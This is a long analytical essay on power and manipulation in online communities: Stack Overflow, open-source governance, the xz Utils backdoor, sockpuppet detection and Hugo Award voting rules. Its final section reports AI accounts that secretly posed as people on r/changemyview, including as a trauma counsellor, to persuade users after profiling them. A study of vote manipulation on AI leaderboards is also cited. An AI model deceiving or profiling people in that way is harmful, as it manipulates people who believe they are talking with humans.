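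The outcome was different on Reddit that year. Moderators closed large communities in protest at new charges for outside software, and the company replaced those who refused to reopen them. Reddit may have been able to find replacements more easily, or Stack Overflow's moderators may have made a demand that was easier for the company to meet. Without figures on how much work stopped, it is hard to know whether the lost labour or the bad publicity had more effect.

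The strike suggests that insiders do not serve only themselves, since the moderators were defending the reliability of the answers, which readers care about, as well as their own discretion. Stack Overflow (2025) later announced a tool that automatically catches much of the repetitive spam. The company presented it as support for volunteers, but it may also weaken their bargaining position in a future dispute, because they cannot withhold work that software does.

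### Fewer barriers since 2025

The company has since begun to reduce the role of points. The same announcement extended "free votes" to all users below the thresholds of 15 and 125 points. Newcomers therefore have some say in who earns reputation, though not in which questions stay open. Stack Overflow hoped that voting would encourage them to return, but reported no measured effect. Free votes could also make voting rings easier to set up, since new accounts can vote without first earning points.

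A second change removed a common reason for closing questions. In late 2025 the company let some users mark a question as asking for opinions, and members could not close it for that reason. After about two months, Stack Overflow staff reported more than 1,600 of these questions, which received about three times as many replies as ordinary ones. Activity on the site rose by 16% from one month to the next. The people asking these questions had a median reputation of 113 points, compared with 11 for people asking for help debugging code, and their accounts were typically about seven years old, so they were not mainly beginners.

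Members objected that people naturally reply more to questions nobody can close, and that some users had chosen the new category by mistake because the form was confusing. Staff accepted that novelty might explain part of the increase. The experiment had no comparison group, and the number of replies does not measure whether they helped later readers. Stack Overflow (2026) opened the experiment to all users on 19 February 2026, again without publishing results.

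In the December post, staff also proposed to stop closing questions. Every suitable question would go into an open "Workshop", and selected members would vote to promote the best into an "Archive". Experienced users would keep much of their influence over what readers see, but could no longer prevent a newcomer from getting an answer. The post's score fell to −31, and one member threatened to leave if the plan went ahead. Staff described the plan as only a concept.

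### A decline that began before AI assistants

The proposal was a response to a severe shortage of questions. Tickoo and colleagues show that activity on Stack Overflow peaked around the start of 2014 and then fell, except for a rise during the pandemic in 2020. The decline therefore began before the AI assistants that people often blame for it. Tickoo and colleagues suggest that the archive had become so complete that fewer people needed to ask. But a complete archive would not by itself explain why regular users left. Dev (2021), in *Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms*, cites figures showing that between 2011 and 2014 the share of stable users fell from 41% to 35%, while the share of questions that were deleted or never answered rose from 22% to 39%.

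ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the fall much steeper. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that the release reduced activity on Stack Overflow by 25%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that this happened within six months and that the losses were greatest for the most widely used languages. Simple questions declined disproportionately. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used AI to sort questions by difficulty and found that basic ones fell from 33% of the total before the release of generative AI to about 7% three years after it.

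Reddit's experience suggests that AI assistants do not draw users away from every community. In the Reddit study, requests for information did not fall in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and the data ruled out a drop of more than 3.4%. Stack Overflow's strictness may have made its users more willing to leave, but programming questions are also unusually well suited to AI assistants, and comparing the two sites does not show how much each factor mattered.

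*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a smaller site in the network, for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The drop coincided with the arrival of AI assistants, but the experts had left earlier. Members with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022. AI assistants can therefore explain much of the fall in questions, but not the earlier loss of experts.

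That loss also shows that people can have points without using the powers that come with them. Experts who leave keep those powers, so they could return and start closing questions the next day. Replacing them has probably become harder because AI assistants now answer most of the simple questions that used to earn newcomers their first few thousand points.

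## Who controls an open-source project

In an open-source project, only a maintainer can accept a change to the code, and only the people already in charge can appoint another maintainer, whereas members of Stack Overflow gain new powers without anyone's approval. Anyone who dislikes how a project is run can copy the code and leave, as defenders of this arrangement point out. This limits maintainers' power, but control of a project also depends on things that nobody can copy.

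### From proposal to release

Suppose a photo program crashes on large files and one of its users writes a fix. On GitHub, the user copies the project, changes the copy and opens a "pull request", asking the maintainers to merge the change into the official version. Automated tests usually run first. A maintainer then reads the code, perhaps asks for revisions, and either merges the request or closes it. Other users receive the fix only when someone with publishing rights releases a new version.

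A maintainer can refuse a contributor's change at every stage. Some projects accept a pull request only if a maintainer has already agreed that the problem needs fixing. During review, a maintainer can close the request or never answer it, which has the same effect and requires no explanation. Even after merging a change, a maintainer can undo it or leave it out of the release.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, cite research showing that whether maintainers accept a contribution depends not only on code quality but also on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review. This favours insiders, but maintainers may have to look after the new code for years, so they have good reason to care whether its author will still be around.

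### Five levers of control

Commit rights, which allow someone to change the official code, are the most visible form of power. Release keys are the credentials needed to publish a new version or prove that it is genuine. The package name is the project's entry in a public registry, from which other people's computers download the program automatically. The trademark determines who may legally use the project's name. Money pays for servers and some maintainers' time.

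Different people can control a project's commit rights, release key, trademark and funding. Someone with commit rights but no release key can rewrite the program, but users may never receive the changes. A company that owns the trademark can stop a rival from using the name, even though the licence lets the rival copy all the code. A sponsor has no vote, but may decide which maintainers can afford to stay.

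### Core and periphery

Researchers often divide a project into a core, whose members are densely connected and do most of the work, and a periphery of loosely attached people. In *Models of core/periphery structures*, Borgatti and Everett (1999) measured how well a group fits this description by comparing the ties between its members with the ties that a perfect core and periphery would have. A computer tries different ways of dividing the group and keeps the one that fits best. A popular version, described in *A simulated annealing heuristic for maximum correlation core/periphery partitioning of binary networks* (2017), compares only the ties within the core, where everyone should be connected, and within the periphery, where nobody should be.

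Take six people, and count two of them as tied if they have reviewed each other's code. Ana, Ben and Carla are all tied to one another. Dan is tied to Ana, Eve to Ben, and Finn to Carla. Dan and Eve are also tied. If Ana, Ben and Carla are the core, six pairs count:

| Pair | Ideal (*x*) | Observed (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Ana–Carla | 1 | 1 |
| Ben–Carla | 1 | 1 |
| Dan–Eve | 0 | 1 |
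| Dan–Finn | 0 | 0 |
| Eve–Finn | 0 | 0 |

The fit is the correlation between the last two columns, whose averages are x̄ = 1/2 and ȳ = 2/3:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²] = 1 / √(1.5 × 1.333) ≈ 0.71

A perfect fit would score 1, but the tie between Dan and Eve lowers the score. Replacing Carla with Dan in the core gives 0.33, and no other division of these six people scores above 0.71.

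The measure shows who works with whom, but not who has power over whom. Finn would be in the periphery whether Carla could veto Finn's work or only comment on it.

A small share of contributors usually does most of the work in an open-source project. Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb studied the early years of the Apache web server and found that 15 of almost 400 contributors had added 88% of the new lines of code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 294 widely used projects. Its estimates imply that people who submitted only one change to a project opened between 5% and 6% of pull requests in 2025, so returning contributors opened nearly all of them. These figures measure how unequally people participate, which doesn't establish that a small group controls the projects.

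### Founders, elections and merit

GitHub gives full control to whoever opens a project, so the founder rules by default. This is an example of Schneider's implicit feudalism. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, relies on many maintainers for particular parts of the system but still has the final say over what enters the official version. Giving one person the final say settles arguments quickly and keeps the design consistent. However, contributors cannot vote the founder out, and if the founder dies or loses interest, there may be no agreed way to choose a successor.

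Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble, began moving away from founder rule in 1997. Its developers now elect a leader every year and can remove the leader or overturn that person's decisions by a general vote. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, gave up his role as its "benevolent dictator for life" in July 2018 after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language. Since 2019 Python's core developers have elected a steering council of five, which they can dismiss with a two-thirds vote. No more than two members may work for the same employer, which makes it harder for one company to capture the council.

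Ordinary users cannot vote in Debian's or Python's elections. Debian's voters have passed an admission process, and Python's core developers vote on who may join them. Elections therefore let core members remove their leaders but give everyone else no say.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred projects, appoints people on merit. The committee that runs a project may invite a contributor who has done enough good work to become a "committer", with the right to change the code, and later to join the committee. A crowd of new accounts therefore can't vote itself into power. But those already in office decide what counts as merit, and Apache holds that merit does not expire, so people can keep their standing after they stop contributing. Insiders also controlled appointments on Croatian Wikipedia. The main difference is that Apache has a board above the projects, elected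 by the foundation's members, which can replace a committee that misbehaves.

In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied how projects put shared governance into writing. They collected governance files from 637 projects on GitHub and compared each project's first version with its latest as of May 2022. In more than half the projects, both versions dated from the same day, so the main results cover at most 279 projects. They used software to sort the rules by the roles they mentioned and the actions they governed.

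The average number of role types rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of action types from 3.86 to 4.46. Much of this happened because later files were longer. When Noori and colleagues compared equal numbers of rules, less than half of each increase remained. Rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6% to 2.7% of all rules. Rules about a project leader fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The article's text reports large falls in rules about authority and individual choice, but its table shows almost none.

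Projects therefore seem to add committees around their leaders more often than they abolish the leader's post. Noori and colleagues reasonably read this as growing maturity, but they analysed documents rather than behaviour, and a founder can publish a detailed constitution and still make every decision.

The finding that Apache's written rules are no stricter for participants than for administrators has a similar weakness. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* used 328 statements from eight guides, mainly about how new projects join Apache under mentors' supervision. It compared strictness using only 63 of them, so it could easily have missed a difference. It also measured strictness by words such as "must" and "may". By that test, "mentors must approve each release" is as strict as "new projects must obtain approval", even though the first gives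 mentors a veto and the second restricts everyone else.

### The right to leave

The standard reply to the charge that open-source leaders form an oligarchy is that anyone can fork the project, which means copying its code to start a rival. Members of the socialist parties Michels studied could also leave, but they had to give up the party's newspapers and offices.

A fork can change how a project is run even when the split doesn't last. In late 2014, contributors to Node.js, a system for running web software, objected to how the company in charge was managing it and started a fork called io.js. The two projects merged in 2015 under a new foundation in which contributors had more say. The fork succeeded partly because many of the most active developers joined it.

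Forking is less likely to succeed when the dissidents lack the time or knowledge to maintain the code. A large program needs constant security fixes, and a fork soon becomes dangerous to use if its developers can't supply them. Forking also fails when control lies outside the code. The fork does not get the trademark, the package name or the millions of computers already set to download the original. Users who would prefer the fork if everyone moved might still stay because nobody else has. Members also can't respond to a takeover by forking until they notice it.

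### The RubyGems dispute

In 2025 two groups fought over tools for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems installs packages of Ruby code, Bundler works out which versions fit together, and the website RubyGems.org distributes the packages. Volunteers and part-time contractors maintained all three. Ruby Central, a charity whose board chooses its own new members, paid for the website. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found no sign that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over RubyGems and Bundler.

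The most detailed account comes from Ruby Central's side. In *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), schneems, who joined the charity's open-source committee after the events, reconstructed them from access logs and interviews. André Arko, the lead maintainer, had resigned as an adviser to Ruby Central in June and launched a new Ruby tool in August with Samuel Giddins, another maintainer. The charity's director of open source wanted to end their access to the website but lacked the necessary administrator rights. Five developers had those rights, including Arko and Giddins.

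On 10 September, at the director's request, one of the five gave the director administrator rights and removed those of Arko, Giddins and a third developer. The three had their access back by 16 September, and by then the maintainers had proposed written rules for removing people. On 18 September Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko and Giddins from the website and the code. The director then removed four maintainers from the shared GitHub account altogether, which schneems calls a mistake. The others in the group quit.

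Control ended up divided:

| Lever | Before September 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit rights | The maintainers | The core team that develops Ruby, which shares management with Ruby Central |
| Bundler's package name, with the right to publish new versions | The maintainers | The core team |
| The website | Ruby Central, with maintainers running it | Ruby Central |
| Trademark in "Bundler" | Untested | Claimed by Arko |
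| Money | Ruby Central and its sponsors | Ruby Central and its sponsors |

Funding pressure may have affected the timing. Ruby Central had lost a $250,000 sponsorship that summer, and some of the removed maintainers said that another sponsor, Shopify, had demanded control of the projects. Ruby Central denied that funding depended on its actions, although a board member wrote publicly that it had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding. According to schneems, by 26 August the director had already mentioned removing Arko, before the conference where the pressure supposedly occurred. This suggests that the plan did not originate at the conference, but a sponsor could still have sped it up.

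The maintainers were also a closed group by some measures. At a meeting on 17 September, four of them said that people should earn administrator rights by contributing code, and that only existing holders should judge who deserved them. Many people had kept their rights after they stopped contributing. When Ruby Central cut access to several teams the next day, 15 developers lost some of their powers, and 14 of them had last contributed in 2022 or earlier. Maintainers also had a financial reason to limit promotions, because commit rights were the usual route to paid work and each newcomer was a possible competitor. Michels's argument about officials who depend on their posts therefore applies better here than to Wikipedia.

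Neither the maintainers nor the board answered to the programmers who used the tools or could claim to represent them. The maintainers had earned their position through more than a decade of work, but outsiders could not remove them. It is fair to call the board's action outside capture of the code, although Ruby Central handed ownership of the code to the core team within about five weeks. It kept the website, where it had a stronger claim, and some influence over the code. Its executive director, Cureton, wrote in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* that it would keep sharing management of both tools with the core team.

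The former maintainers responded by starting gem.coop, an alternative server that copies packages from RubyGems.org. heise's *Final Word* judged that RubyGems.org would probably still remain the main source. Arko had argued that Ruby Central could have forked the code whenever it wanted more control. That is true, but whoever forked would have had to persuade other people to switch, which is why both sides cared so much about the originals.

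Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, says that since the quarrel began the charity has lost nine of the ten contributors it funded, and that it still threatens to sue over Arko's conduct. Arko is a party to the dispute, but the loss of experienced staff fits the walkout that schneems describes. As of July 2026 the two sides had not settled.

### A stranger takes over xz Utils

The takeover of xz Utils, a program that compresses files on most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about two years, whereas Ruby Central's takeover became public within days. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the program. In late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. In spring 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that health problems limited the work,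 that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

Jia Tan had commit rights by the end of 2022 and took over publishing releases in 2023. In February 2024 Jia Tan issued a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers into a large number of computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine had become about half a second slower. Freund traced the cause and published a warning in March, before most systems had installed the new version. The complaining accounts had almost no other presence online, so many investigators believe they were sockpuppets. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them or Jia Tan.

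Jia Tan had done two years of real work and would have passed most tests of merit. The complaints resembled what a sincere critic of oligarchy might write, since one exhausted person really was delaying work on a program that many others needed. The attackers wanted the usual remedy for concentrated power, which is to share it with newcomers. Collin had no colleagues who could question the appointment or share the work. A rule that a second, independent maintainer must check each release would have made the attack harder, but a project with one volunteer cannot follow it.

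### Closing the door to AI-written code

Jia Tan spent two years earning trust. People can now use AI tools to produce a plausible contribution in minutes, but a maintainer still needs time to check it. Programmers call the worst of these contributions "AI slop".

Afroz and colleagues forecast activity in 2025 by extending the pattern from 2023 and 2024. The number of pull requests was 6.8% higher than forecast, and maintainers merged roughly two-fifths of those from one-time contributors instead of the expected half. The method has no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed, and the researchers did not identify which pull requests AI had written. The increase was clearer in reports of security flaws. curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying cash rewards for such reports in January 2026, after the share that were valid had fallen from about one in six to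 one in twenty or thirty.

Raskin and colleagues counted only pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. They found 1,786 across 10,000 popular projects up to July 2026, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. The search relied on a few words and would have missed requests that maintainers closed without using them, so the true number is surely higher. In most cases maintainers gave no reason for the label or the closure, and some said only that the work looked AI-generated to them. With so little explanation, an honest newcomer who is misjudged has little to appeal against.

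*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies on AI use from popular projects and organisations. About 83% allowed AI-written code, usually on condition that a person had checked it, and 15% forbade it. The policies listed 188 countermeasures, including closing pull requests with little or no review (91) and banning users (39). Only nine restricted new or outside contributors as a group, and three stopped accepting pull requests. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts offenders on a public list that blocks their future contributions and that other projects may use. A maintainer's judgement could then shut somebody out of projects where nobody has seen their work.

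Written policies may understate the change, because GitHub has made it easy for projects to exclude outsiders without a written policy. In *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), GitHub announced that projects could turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators. In June it let maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders. It later added a setting that stops outsiders from even reporting problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

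The web browser Ladybird went furthest. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) announced on 5 June that only maintainers would change its code from then on. Kling wrote that the effort behind a large contribution used to be "a reasonable proxy for good faith" and no longer was (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI was not the only reason. The project was also preparing its first public release and wanted clear responsibility for security.

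These restrictions give maintainers more power, but workload explains them better than a desire for control. The risk is that a temporary defence becomes permanent. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on open source which of 11 measures they would probably adopt. Automated checks (73%) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71%) were the most popular. Only 34% favoured rotating the work of sorting submissions or inviting the wider community to help, the measure that would do the most to spread the work, and perhaps the influence, beyond existing maintainers.

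Projects also need new maintainers to succeed the current ones. *You can contribute if you* (2026) warns that AI may let people skip the learning and trust-building that turn contributors into maintainers. A ban on outside code removes that route. Kling acknowledged that many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending changes to projects they cared about, which newcomers can no longer do at Ladybird. Nobody appears to have measured whether projects with such bans appoint fewer maintainers.

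## Fake accounts and organised voting

The accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz Utils could only complain, because the project held no votes. In a community that votes, every extra account gives its owner another vote. An organised group of real people can achieve the same result, and a rule that stops one of these tactics often doesn't stop the other.

### Four ways to pack a vote

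A sudden run of similar votes can have four different origins:

| Who is voting | Example | Would an identity check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with many accounts (sockpuppets) | Administrator elections on Croatian Wikipedia | Yes, if the check is reliable |
| Real people directed from elsewhere (brigading) | Members of one Reddit forum follow a link and vote in another | No, though a minimum period of membership would exclude most of them |
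| People paid to vote | Refunded memberships at the 2024 Hugo Awards | No |
| A sincere minority that organises | The slates at the 2015 Hugo Awards | No |

Voting with fake accounts always involves lying about who is voting. Organised voting need not, and it would be accepted as ordinary politics in most democracies.

The four can also occur together. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote each year for the Hugo Awards, which are prizes for science fiction. In July 2024 that year's convention, Glasgow 2024, announced that it had disqualified 377 of 3,813 final ballots. One group of voters had surnames that differed only in the first letter, which went through the alphabet in order. Another had names that were translations of consecutive numbers. Many of the disqualified ballots favoured one finalist, who lost once the organisers removed those ballots. The organisers had also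 heard, in confidence, that somebody was refunding the membership fees of people who voted as instructed. They disqualified only ballots they were sure no real person had cast, so they probably counted the votes of any real people who took the money.

### Why one person, one vote needs an authority

Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved how hard such attacks are to prevent on a network whose members know each other only through messages. The proof concerns computers, but the reasoning also applies to online accounts. Without an authority to confirm identities, a community can either test each newcomer or let existing members vouch for them.

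A test for fake accounts has to demand something that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. It also has to be easy enough for the honest member with the fewest resources to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass it ρ times. The community would also have to test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another.

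English Wikipedia requires voters to have 500 edits and 30 days' experience, but one person can qualify with one account and then start on another. The editor Johnuniq feared that a hundred voting accounts could be created this way. Qualifying that many would take 50,000 edits, which would deter almost anyone who wasn't being paid.

Vouching is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If a community accepts anyone whom three existing members support, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that a large system without a central authority could keep out false identities only under unrealistic conditions, including nearly equal resources for everybody and simultaneous checks across the whole system.

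The authority can be indirect. A site that allows one account per phone number relies on telephone companies to keep numbers scarce, so its votes become less secure if numbers become cheap. A direct authority has drawbacks too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and that in practice this takes manual or in-person checks. Volunteers who edit anonymously for their own safety might leave rather than submit to such a check.

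### How few accounts it takes

Twenty-one fake accounts can reverse a poll that stands at 510 to 490. When a proposal needs more than a simple majority, blocking it takes fewer accounts than passing it. Under the 70% rule in English Wikipedia's administrator elections, one opposing vote cancels about 2.3 supporting votes (0.7/0.3). Suppose 200 people have voted. A candidate with 145 supporters has 72.5%, and eight fake opposing votes would reduce this to 69.7%. A candidate with 135 supporters has 67.5% and would need 17 fake supporting votes to reach 70%.

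Low turnout makes votes easier to manipulate. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, a post seen by 10,000 people would get 25 votes. If those split 15 to 10, six fake accounts voting with the minority could reverse the outcome.

A large number of votes protects a ranking less than it seems to. Several public leaderboards rank AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation using more than 100,000 real votes and found that many models could gain two or three places if an attacker controlled fewer than 2% of the votes. The simulation does not show that anyone has used this method.

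### Early votes count most

A few early votes can also influence later voters. Observation alone cannot establish this, because a comment with a good early score may simply be a good comment. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit.

The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if the researchers had upvoted it first, and the comments they upvoted ended with ratings 25% higher on average. An early downvote had no lasting effect on average. It led some readers to add another, but it also led more readers than usual to upvote the comment.

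Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little sign that upvoted comments did better by attracting more generous voters rather than by changing opinions. The same groups of voters gave a larger share of upvotes when they saw a higher score. The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, information technology or general news, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

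Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with partly different results. One random upvote raised the final score of a post by 11% on average but did not clearly raise the score of a comment. Random downvotes lowered the final scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Reddit's ranking may explain the difference. The site in the 2013 study listed comments by time, so readers could still see a downvoted comment and upvote it, whereas Reddit moves it down the page. These averages are imprecise because a few posts and comments with very high scores strongly affect them.

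A comment's position affects its votes even without manipulation. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) compared upvotes on Reddit's mental-health forums with a simulation in which votes arrived steadily and went to available comments at random. Early comments did better on Reddit than in the simulation, so longer exposure did not fully explain their advantage.

An early vote can also affect who stays in a community. In a study of 22,856 Stack Overflow users, *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. Users who received one were 12.9% more likely to answer somebody else's question within four weeks. A second upvote had no further effect. Part of the effect came from the site's ranking, which makes upvoted questions more visible and more likely to get an answer. A faction that upvoted its sympathisers'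 new questions might slowly change the membership as well as the scores, though nobody has tested this.

The researchers planned to cast around 14,000 upvotes on Stack Overflow over 121 days in 2022 from accounts they controlled. Stack Overflow apparently had not stopped the accounts by the time the researchers deleted them several months later, which suggests that a fake account is hard to notice if it spreads its votes among strangers.

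### Catching sockpuppets, and accusing the innocent

In *An Army of Me* (2017), Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues searched for sockpuppets among 2.9 million accounts in nine communities that discussed news, sport and entertainment. They treated two accounts as belonging to the same person if both had posted from the same internet address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. To avoid misidentifying people who merely shared a large network, they excluded the busiest 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts that had used the most addresses. They found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

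The paired sockpuppet accounts wrote more like each other than like ordinary users, and they voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for random pairs. But many were not trying to deceive anyone. In about 30% of the groups that Kumar and colleagues classified, the accounts had nearly identical names, so other members could easily have guessed that they belonged to the same person. When sockpuppets met in a discussion, one supported the other only about 30% of the time.

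Kumar and colleagues then trained software to recognise sockpuppets from their activity, their writing and other members' reactions to them. Given one sockpuppet and one ordinary account, it rated the sockpuppet as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given one sockpuppet and asked to pick out its partner, it scored 91%. That figure may overstate the software's ability, because the researchers had defined pairs by their habit of posting together, and the software could use the same habit as a clue. The data would also have missed any operator careful enough to use a different IP address for each account.

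Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest people, because sockpuppets are rare. In these communities they made up about one account in 790. Among 100,000 accounts, a detector that caught 90% of sockpuppets and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest users would catch about 113 sockpuppets and flag about 1,000 innocent people. The true share of sockpuppets is probably higher, since the researchers used strict criteria, but the software's 68% is also far below this hypothetical detector's performance. Such a score can justify a closer look by a moderator, but not an automatic ban. The people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are couples and housemates who share an internet connection and an interest, and members who keep a second account for a sensitive subject.

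Newer methods often look for coordination across a whole group. They link accounts that repeatedly do the same unusual thing at nearly the same time, and flag clusters that are unlikely to arise by chance. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for voting rings on Stack Overflow this way. Other new methods use language models to compare writing styles. Luc Raszewski and Christine De Kock reported in 2025 that a model that adapted to each suspected operator on Wikipedia flagged accounts with greater precision than a general one.

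In late 2025, the English Wikipedia stopped publishing the IP addresses of people who edit without an account. This protects their privacy, but fewer volunteers can now compare addresses, a traditional way to spot fake accounts.

All these methods detect accounts that behave alike, so they can also flag friends who agree or members of a sincere campaign.

### The 2015 Hugo Awards

A voting rule can limit what an organised bloc gains without anyone having to judge the bloc's motives. The Hugo Awards adopted such a rule after a minority of members won most of the nominations in 2015. Members first nominate works and then rank the finalists. In 2015, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists.

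Early that year, Brad Torgersen and Theodore Beale published overlapping lists of recommended works, or slates, on blogs. Torgersen's was for a campaign called the Sad Puppies, and Beale's was for the Rabid Puppies. Quinn and Schneier (2016) write in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* that Torgersen chose works mainly for philosophical reasons. File 770, a science fiction news site, reported that 61 of the announced finalists came from one or both slates and 24 from neither.

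Quinn and Schneier explain the result with an imaginary election. In it, 800 voters each nominate three works and spread their 2,400 nominations over 20 candidates, which might receive between 80 and 160 each. Another 200 voters all nominate the same five works. Those works receive 200 nominations each, so a fifth of the voters choose all the finalists.

The real figures were similar. In the category for novelettes (long short stories), about 29% of voters nominated more slate works than non-slate works. The other 71% were so divided that only a quarter of them nominated any of the five most popular non-slate works. The organisers disqualified one slate story, and the next in line replaced it. According to The Hugo Awards' *2015 Hugo Awards*, the finalists in that category had between 72 and 267 nominations. When voters compared all five finalists, they chose the replacement, which must have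 been the one with 72.

Members can also vote for "No Award" in the final round. "No Award" won five categories, as many as in all the awards' previous years combined. The only slate finalist to win was a popular film that would almost certainly have reached the final anyway.

Supporters of the slates replied, correctly, that they had paid their membership fees and broken no rule. Some also claimed that a clique of insiders had quietly arranged nominations for years. A three-time administrator of the awards answered that block voting is easy to see in the ballots and that there had been no sign of it. The suspicion is still relevant to oligarchy, because a ruling group might well rewrite the rules after outsiders win. In 2015, 5,950 members cast final ballots, but only 248 people voted on the new counting rule at the business meeting, 186 of them in favour. But the rule does not mention slates,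 and it would restrain a bloc of insiders in the same way.

### How the replacement rule works

Supporters named the rule E Pluribus Hugo, "out of many, a Hugo". Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo* sets out three steps, which the organisers repeat until only the required number of finalists remains:

1. Each ballot has one point and divides it equally among the works it nominated that are still in the running.
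2. Find the two works with the fewest points.
3. Of those two, eliminate the one with fewer nominations.

Take 38 voters and two places. Twelve members of a bloc nominate both X and Y, and a thirteenth nominates only X. Among the others, seven nominate only A, six only B, four both A and B, and eight only C. Under the old rule X and Y would win, so 13 voters would fill both places. The new rule counts the same ballots like this:

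| Work | Nominations | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 | Points in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 13 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Y | 12 | 6 (eliminated) | – | – |
| A | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 (eliminated) |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 (eliminated) | – |

The bloc divides its points between X and Y, so they are the two lowest in the first round and one must eliminate the other. X then receives the bloc's full support and survives. The finalists are X and A, so the bloc wins one place with about a third of the voters.

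Comparing nominations in the last step removes most of the incentive for people to nominate only their favourite work. A simpler rule that eliminated whichever work had the fewest points would have created this incentive, because every further nomination would take points away from the favourite.

Quinn and Schneier added imaginary blocs to the real nominations from 2014 to find out how large a perfectly disciplined bloc would have to be:

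| Places won, out of five | Share of voters needed under the old rule | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% |

The rule would have had a smaller effect on the actual 2015 ballots. In the categories that Quinn and Schneier could recount, it would have removed only ten slate works in all, but every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. A counting rule cannot help a majority much when its votes are scattered over hundreds of works.

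Members ratified the rule in 2016 and first used it in 2017. It was still in force in 2024, according to Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024). It seems to do little harm to popular works. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) found that the rule generally selects works with many nominations, and that the winners were always among the seven most-nominated works. The rule depends on each ballot coming from a different person, and it does not apply to the final vote, where the 2024 fraud occurred.

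### What AI has changed

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months, breaking the forum's rules on AI. Some of the accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used a second AI model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

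In a draft summary, the researchers reported that their accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. They dropped plans to publish after the public outcry, so outsiders have not been able to check the full analysis. The comparison may overstate how persuasive the AI was, because the human average includes hasty replies from people who made little effort to persuade. A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed, and the change may not have lasted. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as members. According to the researchers, no user complained that the comments looked AI-written, although Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts.

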